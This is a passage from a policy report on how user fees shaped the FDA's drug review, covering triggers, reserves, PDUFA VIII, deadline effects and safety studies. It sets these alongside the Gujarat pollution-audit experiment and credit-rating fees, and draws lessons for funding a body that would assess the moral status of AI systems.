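The FDA can protect its fees by moving public money from other work into drug review. In August 2025, agency sources told the trade publication Pink Sheet that a House budget bill might force it to do so (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026*). Some of the budget cut would then fall on activities that have no fees or trigger to protect them.

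The government can also breach the spending condition after Congress has granted enough money, by not spending it. Mass layoffs raised this fear about the FDA's separate fee programme for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines. A summary in Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees* warns that the agency could lose its biosimilar fees and that staff could face fines or jail.

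Drug companies support the trigger. In the latest negotiations, the FDA wanted to loosen it by letting public spending fall further below the minimum before the fees stopped, partly because of the "uncertain budgetary environment" (FDA, 2025). Industry refused. Its negotiators called the trigger an important protection for the programme and feared that companies would end up paying an even larger share (FDA, 2025, minutes of 4 December).

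The public share has shrunk despite the trigger, because the trigger's minimum rises with prices but not with the growth of the programme. A rule requiring a fixed proportion of public money would have kept the share steady, but the FDA would have had much less money whenever Congress refused to match the fees.

Whether a status body should want a trigger depends on its legislature. If a small budget cut would shut an agency down, lawmakers who value its work have a strong reason not to make the cut, but those who want to close it can do so easily. In a state that has already voted to deny AI systems moral status, a trigger could allow a minor budget amendment to close the body.

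### What the FDA's troubles in 2025 revealed

The FDA lost many employees to layoffs and voluntary departures in fiscal 2025, yet the fee money it spent on pay rose from $918 million to $972 million. Industry negotiators had already asked about the increase before Gingery (2026) drew attention to it in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending*. Officials gave initial answers and promised a fuller explanation, according to the minutes of a February meeting (FDA, 2026).

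The agency's count of working time on drug review also rose, from 5,001 to 5,153 full-time equivalents. Headquarters gained 123 and the centre for biological products gained 96, while the main drug review centre lost 41 and the inspections office lost 30. The count includes paid leave as time worked, so it may have missed some of the loss in staff who were actually working.

Fees did not guarantee that the FDA could hire. The workload adjustment had provided for four new reviewer posts in the main drug centre, but the centre had filled only one by the end of the year. The programme's unspent balance grew from $297 million to $414 million as operating costs fell by about a third. A large balance is therefore a poor measure of whether a public body can do its job, since a government that controls hiring can leave it with money but too few experts.

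The shutdown began on 1 October 2025, when the government's funding lapsed, and lasted until 12 November. Until Congress passed an appropriation act for fiscal 2026, the FDA had no authority to collect that year's fees. It could keep working on applications it already had, using fees carried over from earlier years, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee, even from companies ready to pay.

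The reserve was large enough for a shutdown of that length. The FDA could not spend $79 million of the $414 million because earlier appropriation acts had never released it. The remaining $335 million could cover about 11.5 weeks of fee-funded work, and the shutdown lasted just over six. If the reserve had also needed to replace all the public money in the programme, it would have lasted about ten weeks. These figures describe the balance just before the shutdown, not how much the FDA then spent.

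Late renewals have strained the same reserve. In 2022 Congress renewed the fees on the last day of September, in an act that also included stopgap government funding and aid to Ukraine. The FDA had to draw on reserves when the new fiscal year began and pleaded with companies to pay quickly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. Most of the programme fees had arrived by 10 November.

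A reserve of 10 to 14 weeks can keep the FDA running through a late budget vote or an ordinary shutdown, but not through a year without a budget. A body that classifies the moral status of AI systems would probably need a larger reserve, because few voters would notice if it stopped work, whereas patients and drug companies both press Congress to reopen the FDA.

### The proposal for 2028 to 2032

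Talks on PDUFA VIII opened on 4 November 2025, during the shutdown. Industry supported the programme but wanted to restrain its growth. It asked for limits on new staff, a cap on the inflation adjustment, an end to the annual workload adjustment and a lower ceiling on the reserve. The FDA replied in February that the inflation adjustment only covers cost increases that have already happened, so a cap would amount to a cut. It was willing to discuss an outside review of its efficiency if industry left the inflation adjustment unchanged and the parties agreed on a cap for workload increases.

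The FDA also wanted to collect fees for some drugs that had not been charged. A company can win approval of a drug for a rare disease without paying an application fee, then later add a common disease to the drug's approved uses. The agency called this a loophole. Industry answered that Congress had designed the exemption to encourage research on rare diseases, and that a charge would discourage smaller companies (FDA, 2025, minutes of 11 December). The FDA pointed out that these drugs had large sales and that other companies were paying higher fees to cover them.

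The Trump administration also wanted "America First" terms, which had little to do with paying for reviews and would reward companies with a discount for testing drugs in the United States. In exchange, industry sought faster FDA review of early human trials, according to *PDUFA VIII* by the American Action Forum, a think tank. The FDA refused to include that in the negotiations. The Forum doubts that the discount will change much, because it doesn't address the time and cost that often lead companies to run early trials abroad.

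The FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) sets out the main terms, including the fee changes that only Congress can make:

- Companies would pay half the application fee if the application included data from at least one early ("phase 1") trial based in the United States that began after 1 October 2027.
- Only companies based in the United States could receive the small-business waiver.
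- A company that had avoided the application fee with a rare-disease drug would pay half a fee when it first applied to add a use outside rare diseases.
- Companies could meet the FDA before applying, and again after an inspection, to deal with problems at their factories. The FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, to resolve faults that an inspection had found.

The administration got its discount, the FDA got its fee on rare-disease drugs, and industry got more contact with reviewers and an outside assessment of how the FDA handles applications. The Chamber also welcomed dedicated money to rebuild the review staff, which means companies' fees would help reverse the effects of the government's own layoffs.

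The discount need not reduce the FDA's income, because the agency can raise the standard fee to reach its target. Application fees would have to supply $327 million in 2027. If there were 68 full applications and half qualified for the discount, the standard fee would rise from $4.8 million to $6.4 million, and the discounted fee would be $3.2 million. Companies that tested their drugs abroad would subsidise those that did not. A government could use an AI status body's fees in the same way, for instance by giving a discount to developers that trained their models at home. The body would then have to administer an industrial policy unrelated to moral status.

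Negotiations closed in May 2026 (FDA, 2026). The FDA held a public meeting on 16 September and took written comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. BIO (2026), which helped negotiate the letter, supports it, as does the Chamber.

Even with that support, the vote may not go smoothly. The FDA relies so heavily on the fees that many members of Congress think they must pass the renewal bill, which makes it an attractive place to attach other demands. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) expected the White House or Congress to be tempted to use the bill as a bargaining chip.

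### Tobacco fees without the negotiation

The FDA also regulates tobacco, and in 2009 Congress created a very different kind of fee to fund that work. The statute fixes the total, and each tobacco company pays a part based on its market share. The FDA expects to collect $712 million in fiscal 2027. If that were split by market share alone, a company with 30 per cent of the market would owe about $214 million. It would owe the same amount if it submitted no applications that year or if the FDA rejected all of them. This report calls that kind of charge a levy, although its legal name is a user fee.

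The tobacco fee has no expiry date, so the FDA doesn't have to bargain with tobacco companies every five years to keep it. The agency's tobacco centre receives no ordinary public money. Congress must still authorise the FDA to collect and spend the fee each year through an appropriation act, so a levy of this kind leaves a legislature with power over the budget.

A fixed total loses value as prices rise. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026 the tobacco centre's budget rose by less than 1 per cent, from $682 million to $688 million, while fees for the human drugs programme rose by 39 per cent. The tobacco centre's budget has therefore shrunk in real terms, and raising the total would require a new law. Congress could have avoided this by linking the total to inflation, as it did with drug fees, without letting tobacco companies negotiate over it periodically.

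## What user fees did to the drug regulator's priorities and decisions

The 1992 bargain provided money for reviewers and set target dates for reviews, and these could affect decisions in opposite ways. More reviewers can examine an application more thoroughly in the same number of months, but a deadline may force them to decide before they are satisfied. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, draw this as a curve on which the risk to patients rises as review time falls. A deadline moves the agency along the curve towards higher risk, while extra staff lower the whole curve, so the net effect on patient safety can't be predicted from theory alone.

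A legislature could charge developers fees to fund a status body without promising them a decision date, or it could set deadlines for a body that taxpayers fund. If deadlines caused most of the harm at the FDA, a status body could charge fees without setting deadlines. But the FDA got both in the same year, and most research on PDUFA measures their combined effect.

### How much faster reviews became

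The fullest early account is *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Between 1993 and 2001, the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs. But the median for biological medicines rose from 15 months to 22, with large swings in between, partly because the FDA received so few applications for them.

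Reviews were already getting faster before PDUFA, so the law doesn't explain the whole fall in review times from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Grabowski and Wang report a regression estimate by Berndt and colleagues (2005) that accounts for the earlier trend and attributes about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months per drug, to the law. The estimate combines the effects of fees and deadlines. The fees clearly contributed, since they allowed the FDA to increase its review staff from about 1,300 full-time equivalents in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001.

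Some of the gains did not last. For standard drugs whose active ingredient was new to the US market ("new molecular entities"), the median approval time fell to 13 months in 1998 and then rose back to 20 months by 2000. More applications were going through several rounds of review. The share of successful standard applications that the FDA approved in the first round fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent by 2001.

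The deadlines helped to cause extra rounds of review. The FDA met its target by sending the company any formal answer, including an "approvable" letter, which promised approval if the company fixed certain problems. If the FDA sent such a letter in month 10, the company took four months to reply and the second review took six, the drug would take 20 months to reach patients even though the FDA had met its deadline. Industry and the FDA both acknowledged that the targets were producing extra rounds, and agreed that the agency would warn companies earlier about faults in their applications.

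Faster reviews may also have encouraged companies to develop more drugs. Chorniy and colleagues studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA reviews took longer, according to a Mercatus Center summary. This is a correlation, and some diseases may have both slow reviews and few new drugs because the science is hard.

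### The work that fees did not pay for

While drug review grew, the rest of the FDA shrank. GAO compared the last year before the law with fiscal 2000:

| | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on other work | $606m (83% of total) | $782m (71%) |
| Staff on other work | 7,736 (86%) | 6,571 (74%) |
| Staff on drug and biologic review | 1,277 (14%) | 2,346 (26%) |

The other work included food safety, medical devices, generic drugs and factory inspections. The FDA reported that it was inspecting device makers less often and did not routinely inspect makers of lower-risk products.

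User fees explain only part of this shift. Between 1994 and 2001 the FDA had to find about $250 million for compulsory federal pay rises that Congress had not funded. The trigger made it risky to take the money from drug review, so the agency cut staff elsewhere. Without the trigger, the agency would still have had to make cuts, but it could have spread them more evenly.

The trigger also diverted money because officials could not tell until the end of the year exactly how much public money had gone to drug reviews, so they spent more than the minimum to be safe. According to GAO's figures, the excess came to about $107 million over nine years. It was highest in 1996 and 1997, when the FDA was especially anxious to meet its targets. The 1997 renewal then set the new minimum at what the agency had spent that year, 18 per cent above the old one, which made the extra spending to meet the deadlines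 a permanent requirement on the public budget.

User fees brought more money for drug review but also more work for reviewers. The 1997 renewal shortened the deadlines and added targets for holding meetings with companies while they were still developing a drug. A typical meeting during clinical testing involved 17 reviewers from six disciplines. Reviewers estimated that a comprehensive meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, and the upper figure is about a third of one reviewer's working year. The FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings of all kinds in 2001. Over the five years covered by the renewal, fee income was about $57 million below the FDA's forecast because companies submitted fewer applications than expected, so the agency had to use fees saved from earlier years to keep its reviewers.

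Training suffered in one of the two review centres. The FDA encouraged reviewers to spend about 20 days a year on training and professional development. Reviewers in the main drug centre averaged 19 days, but those in the centre for biological products averaged 12. Officials told GAO that reviewers were giving up training to meet the deadlines.

The FDA also lost specialists faster than comparable agencies. Between 1998 and 2000, 14.1 per cent of its statisticians left each year, against 7.3 per cent across the government and 3.7 per cent at the National Institutes of Health. For doctors the rates were 10.5, 9.0 and 4.7 per cent. GAO concluded only that the fee programme "may be" contributing to the turnover. It had no such figures from before the programme, and drug companies would have tried to hire experienced reviewers at higher salaries however the FDA was funded.

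*Resources for the Drug Safety System*, a chapter of a 2007 Institute of Medicine report, describes a similar imbalance inside the FDA's main drug centre. Between 1996 and 2004, fee-funded posts in new drug review rose from 600 to 1,320, while the office that monitored drugs already on sale grew from 52 people to 90. The law had mostly forbidden the FDA to spend fees on that monitoring. The Institute's committee did not object to performance goals in principle, but found the "strings" attached to the money the most troubling part of the arrangement.

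It recommended that Congress pay for the additional safety work from general taxation. Its fallback options included a tax on prescriptions. Ten cents per prescription would have raised more than $100 million a year. Patients would probably have borne the cost, but drug companies could not have bargained over the tax in return for faster reviews.

### Changes to the law at each renewal

Companies gained more than quick reviews from the five-yearly renewals. For *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) read every earlier renewal bill in full, and the public comments and minutes for the 2022 renewal. They found that the renewals had changed the evidence needed for approval, accelerated routes to approval, what companies may tell doctors and the arrival of cheaper generic drugs. Most of the changes favoured industry by lowering standards, shortening reviews or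 giving companies a larger part in FDA decisions. They argue that the FDA's need for the money and the urgency of passing each bill on time may give companies an advantage.

This is good evidence that renewal bills have carried changes that favour industry, but it doesn't show that Congress would have rejected those changes without the fees. Patients with serious illnesses had been demanding faster access to drugs for years. Grabowski and Wang trace the FDA's special routes for life-threatening diseases to pressure from AIDS activists in the 1980s. The agency set up one such programme in 1988 and another, accelerated approval, in 1992. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for its effect on something likely to predict a benefit, such as how long a tumour takes to grow, before the company has shown that patients live longer.

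Such routes have since become common. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of new products had used at least one special designation or faster route. The average number of priority approvals more than doubled after 1992. The paper attributes the growth in approvals to a series of laws and regulations, of which PDUFA was only one.

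*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a critique of the FDA prompted by its approval of an Alzheimer's drug, links six successive fee laws to a more cooperative relationship between the agency and industry. It also suggests using the next fee law to change the FDA's priorities, since Congress is unlikely to fund the agency entirely from taxes. Renewing a fee law can tighten the rules as easily as loosen them if someone in the negotiations asks for stricter ones.

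Few people without industry connections have taken part in the FDA's public meetings on renewing user fees. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, studied the minutes of 22 meetings that the FDA held with the public alongside three rounds of negotiations. In the latest round they examined, 45 of the 54 participants had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to drug companies. Only one organisation that pays for medicines, such as an insurer, attended in any of the three rounds. Regulatory flexibility was the most common subject, coming up at 18 of the 22 meetings, while the monitoring of drugs already on sale came up at 14.

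Most of the groups that might have balanced the companies' influence had some connection to the industry. Such a connection does not prove that a patient group repeated its donor's views, and the minutes give few details of what people said. An AI status body could have the same problem with the groups it consults if developers help to fund them.

### Withdrawals and reports of harm

Drugs approved after PDUFA were withdrawn for safety reasons at a slightly higher rate than drugs approved before it. Comparing these rates is the simplest test of critics' argument that faster reviews let dangerous drugs through. GAO counted 6 safety withdrawals among the 193 new molecular entities that the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992, and 9 among the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000. At the earlier rate, 8 of the 259 would have been withdrawn, one fewer than the actual number.

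A different grouping of the years gives a much more alarming result. The withdrawal rate was 1.56 per cent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34 per cent for those approved from 1997 to 2000. These rates represent two and seven withdrawn drugs respectively, and the FDA had approved five of the seven in 1997. The FDA objected that these numbers were too small to support a conclusion. GAO defended its analysis, but the FDA had the better argument. Withdrawals also depend on which other treatments are available. The FDA left Rezulin, a diabetes drug, on sale despite deaths from liver failure until it had approved safer drugs with similar benefits.

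Grabowski and Wang used a more sensitive measure, the number of reports of serious harm in a drug's launch year and the next two years. They studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 and adjusted for sales, the type of drug, the patients who used it and how long it had been on sale abroad. Drugs with shorter reviews did not have significantly more reports. In one version of their model, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths a year, but the association disappeared in their preferred version and may have come from a few unusual drugs. Doctors file these reports voluntarily, so many cases go unrecorded.

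Grabowski and Wang's result for review time may miss one way in which speed affects safety, because they hold constant how long a drug had been on sale abroad. A drug sold abroad for a year before its US launch had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than a drug launched first in the United States. Use abroad had already revealed some of the risks. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, the share of new drugs introduced first in the United States rose from 2 or 3 per cent in the 1980s to 60 per cent in 1998. If PDUFA caused part of that change, it exposed American patients to more unknown risks, even if reviewers did their work just as well. Much of that risk would have been transferred from patients in other countries, since some country has to use a new drug first.

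Grabowski and Wang describe earlier, less reassuring work by Olson, which found that shorter reviews between 1990 and 1995 were associated with more adverse reactions that led to death or hospital treatment. Olson also found that priority drugs carried higher risks than standard ones. Grabowski and Wang agree, and attribute this to the novelty of priority drugs, a risk the FDA knowingly accepts when patients have few other treatments. Together, the studies give only weak support to the claim that shorter reviews made drugs less safe in general.

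### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline could do harm even if quick reviews are usually safe, because it may rush reviewers who still have unanswered questions in month six, though not those who finish an easy application in four months. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) compares this with a dean who gives professors at most 30 minutes to grade each paper. The limit doesn't affect a professor who normally takes 15 minutes, but one who normally takes an hour has to finish sooner and may grade less well.

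The FDA's deadlines changed when it approved drugs. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) analysed 1,034 new drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated that, under the six-month target for priority drugs, a drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and about twelve times as likely as in month eight. No such peak appeared before the targets existed. For standard drugs, the chance of approval peaked in month 12 while the target was 12 months. After the target moved to 10 months, approvals in month 10 also jumped, although the fall after that month was not statistically significant.

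Money can't explain a peak that moves when the deadline moves. But the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the targets. Carpenter and his co-authors point out that a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a bad decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

Whether the rush harmed patients is much more controversial. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the first results in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008). They reported serious safety problems in 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline and in 3 per cent of other drugs. A serious problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

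The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also argued that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, we could learn little about deadlines by comparing these drugs with the rest. But only 88 of the 314 drugs in Carpenter's data were in the near-deadline group, so the two sides must have used different definitions or records.

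Carpenter corrected the data that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. In the new figures, 15 per cent of the 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) had serious problems, against 5 per cent of the 226 others (about 11). At the others' rate, only four or five near-deadline drugs would have had problems, so the finding depends on eight or nine drugs. A few errors in either set of records could change it substantially.

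The 2012 paper covered a longer period and used more tests. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, but withdrawals are so rare that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. The near-deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts, but they were not significantly more likely to have a dosage form, such as a particular tablet, disappear from the market.

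The 2007 paper compares drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved very early and with drugs approved after the deadline, and finds a difference from both. This partly answers the objection that drugs with hidden problems may take longer to review, and so cluster near the deadline even without rushing. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, the drugs that took longest should have had the most problems.

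Carpenter and his co-authors suggest that rushing causes harm at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In 2003, FDA staff complained to government inspectors about a rush to finish labels. In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and his co-authors also found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee. The evidence of fewer committee reviews was weaker for drugs approved close to the deadline, where it was statistically significant in only one of two models.

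Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had written the agency's reply to the 2008 study, so he had an institutional interest in the answer. His involvement is a reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong. The timing effect is solid, but the safety effect, though plausible, is too uncertain for anyone to use Carpenter's figures to estimate what a deadline would do elsewhere.

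Deadlines can also affect drug reviews when no law or fee agreement sets them. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes laxer screening of drugs that come up for approval at the end of a month or year, when regulators try to finish pending work. It suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before release. If this pattern is real, removing the fees would not end all rushed reviews.

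### Did the fees buy approvals?

The share of reviewed drugs that won approval rose from 60 per cent in the early 1990s to 80 per cent by 2000, according to the review for emergency physicians. The rise could mean that user fees made the FDA more lenient, but several other explanations also fit. Companies began to meet the FDA earlier and could correct weak trials before applying. They may also have dropped more doubtful drugs once each application carried a large fee. Patients also pressed for access throughout the period.

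The studies of timing and safety can show that an approval came early or that problems followed, but not whether fees made approval more likely, because their samples contain only approved drugs. Carpenter and his co-authors explain that the FDA did not consistently provide data on the applications it rejected.

The terms of the fee programme give some grounds for doubting that companies were buying approvals. The FDA keeps the application fee whether it approves or refuses, and it can meet its deadline with any complete answer. First-round approvals became less common between 1998 and 2001, when the agency's reliance on fees was growing. If the agency had simply been selling approvals, they would probably have become more common. However, staff knew that their jobs depended on the programme's survival. Some employees told the Institute of Medicine's committee that they saw no effect on their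 daily work, while others worried about what would happen if industry became dissatisfied and Congress failed to replace the money. That worry could make an agency more accommodating even if it never traded a particular approval for a particular payment.

The effects of the fees are hard to separate from those of the deadlines because one law introduced both in 1992, for the whole country and for nearly every new drug. Researchers can compare the FDA before and after the law, but not with a similar agency that received the money without the deadlines. The FDA also could not have met the deadlines without the fees, and missing the deadlines would have put the fees at risk.

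Comparing companies that paid the application fee with those that didn't is an unreliable way to test whether fees made the FDA lenient. From 1997 to 2001 an average of 22 per cent of applicants paid no application fee, but the exempt drugs often treated rare diseases or came from small companies, so they differed from the others in ways that affect approval. More importantly, the FDA pools the money and depends on the industry as a whole. If that dependence made it lenient, it might be equally lenient towards companies that paid nothing, and the comparison would find no effect.

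The 2012 paper partly separates the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the money. It still finds the bunching after controlling for the number of staff in the drug centre. It also finds that approvals came faster when the centre had more staff, which suggests that the money contributed to speed independently of the deadlines. This does not isolate the influence of depending on industry, since public money could have paid for the same reviewers.

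Much of the best-documented trouble came from conditions attached to the fees. Deadlines caused approvals to bunch together. The trigger and the limits on spending helped leave other work short of money, and the expiry date gave companies a regular chance to change the law. A regulator can charge firms without any of these conditions. The Institute's committee believed that other US agencies charged fees with less demanding conditions, although it had not studied them exhaustively. But drug companies accepted the fees only because they got something in return, and AI developers would probably ask for something too.

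### Lessons for a status body

The FDA's deadlines help companies because a company cannot sell a new drug until the agency decides. A status body's deadlines could instead work against developers. Under the tier scheme in the first section, an AI system remains ordinary property until an assessor moves it to a higher tier. If its developer can sell, copy and delete it in the meantime, the developer benefits from delay and could stall by handing over information slowly. A deadline would then protect the system, provided that the law gave it temporary protection when the deadline passed without a decision. Without that protection, a deadline would give the developer even more reason to stall.

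But if developers needed a classification before they could release a model, they would want speed as much as drug companies do, and competition could make even a few weeks valuable. The evidence on decisions bunching before deadlines would then apply directly. The body could limit the damage by allowing itself one extension for a stated reason and having a second team review a sample of the decisions made in the last weeks before a deadline.

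No patients would be waiting for decisions about the moral status of AI systems. This weakens the case for accepting rushed reviews, because much of the benefit of PDUFA came from getting treatments to sick people sooner. It also makes the FDA an imperfect guide to how strongly fee payers influence a regulator. Drug companies and many patient groups wanted faster approvals, so the FDA was partly responding to the public when it sped them up. A status body that moved towards what developers wanted could not justify the change in the same way.

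A status body's mistakes would also be much harder to find than a drug regulator's. Doctors report bad reactions to drugs, and researchers can count withdrawals and warnings, yet researchers have still argued for years about a difference of eight or nine drugs. A status body that wrongly classified a system as a tool might never learn of the error, because there is no agreed test to check its answer. It would have to judge its work by the procedures it followed, such as having separate teams assess the same system without seeing each other's results. A funder could more easily push such a body to meet deadlines than to be right, because only its record on deadlines could be clearly measured.

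GAO's findings about neglected work apply well to a body that classifies AI systems. If developers paid for first assessments and the law barred the body from spending those fees on anything else, reassessing older systems, investigating complaints and improving the tests would depend on whatever public money was left. These duties matter more for AI than the equivalent work for many drugs, because a developer can alter a system after its first assessment. The fee should therefore cover the whole programme from the start.

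Staff losses would hurt a small body more than they hurt the FDA. If a body with 20 specialists lost them at the rate the FDA lost statisticians, nearly half of the original 20 would be gone within four years. Many would probably go to the developers they had been assessing, which could pay more. User fees could fund competitive salaries, but only if the government let the body set its own pay.

Regular renewal of the funding law may be the most dangerous feature to copy. The thresholds between tiers would be more open to argument than the evidence for a drug, and a developer might get a threshold moved in the next funding bill instead of contesting a particular decision. A legislature could reduce this risk by keeping the classification rules in a separate law and giving the funding no expiry date. It could still review both whenever it wished, but developers could not use a funding deadline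 to rush the review.

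## What happens when firms choose and pay their own assessors

A drug company cannot take its application from the FDA to a more lenient American regulator, but firms in many other industries can choose their assessors and pay them directly. Factories hire pollution auditors this way, and bond issuers hire credit rating agencies. Researchers have measured how this arrangement affects assessors' findings in both markets, and in one they changed the terms as an experiment.

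### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

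Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants in the ordinary market reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

To check the audit reports, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that contained only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without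 looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

These readings come from an experiment covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. The Board let the researchers change the terms for about half of the 473 plants that had to submit audits in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers visited a sample of the other plants, which had kept the ordinary terms.

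| | Ordinary market | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that affected auditors | Engineers rechecked a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

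To calculate the bonus, the researchers took the gap between each auditor's readings and the engineers', scaled it so that they could combine different pollutants, and averaged it. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they audited a plant in the reformed system, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued in the reformed system, where 39 per cent of audit readings for airborne particles still fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

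The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between pollutants measured on different scales. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary market account for much of the reduction, and the estimate roughly halves if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and her co-authors argue that those readings were genuine.

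Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The Board's penalties probably explain this. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those against plants just above it. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest classification of an AI system would likewise do little for the system unless a law attached duties to that classification.

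### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show what paying auditors from a central pool would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues also think that some parts would fail without the others. If auditors were paid centrally but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones. Without rechecks, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the plant as a bribe. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to cover any measurements.

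There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, having fallen until then. Reports from the ordinary market showed no similar jump. However, the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

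The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment didn't test a pool funded by the polluting industry, which could have pressured whoever ran it.

Gujarat's later policy separates choice from payment more clearly. Since 2015 the state has used software to assign auditors to plants at random, and the plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country also needs pooled fees, so that plants don't pay auditors directly. Pooling would help, since a plant that pays its auditor directly can delay the money or quietly add to it. But an auditor gains much less from pleasing a plant once the fee is fixed and the next year's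 auditor is chosen at random. It is therefore probably more important to stop firms from choosing their assessors than to stop them from paying for the assessments.

A status body could assign assessors to developers at random even if developers paid for every assessment. Each assignment might need to last several years, because an assessor would take time to learn how a developer trains and runs its systems. Duflo and her co-authors suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

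### When Standard & Poor's began to charge the companies it rated

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to study the effect of charging issuers, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

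When only Moody's charged bond issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap closed. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain why the gap closed, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate issuers paid by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for a typical issue in 1974. S&P raised ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

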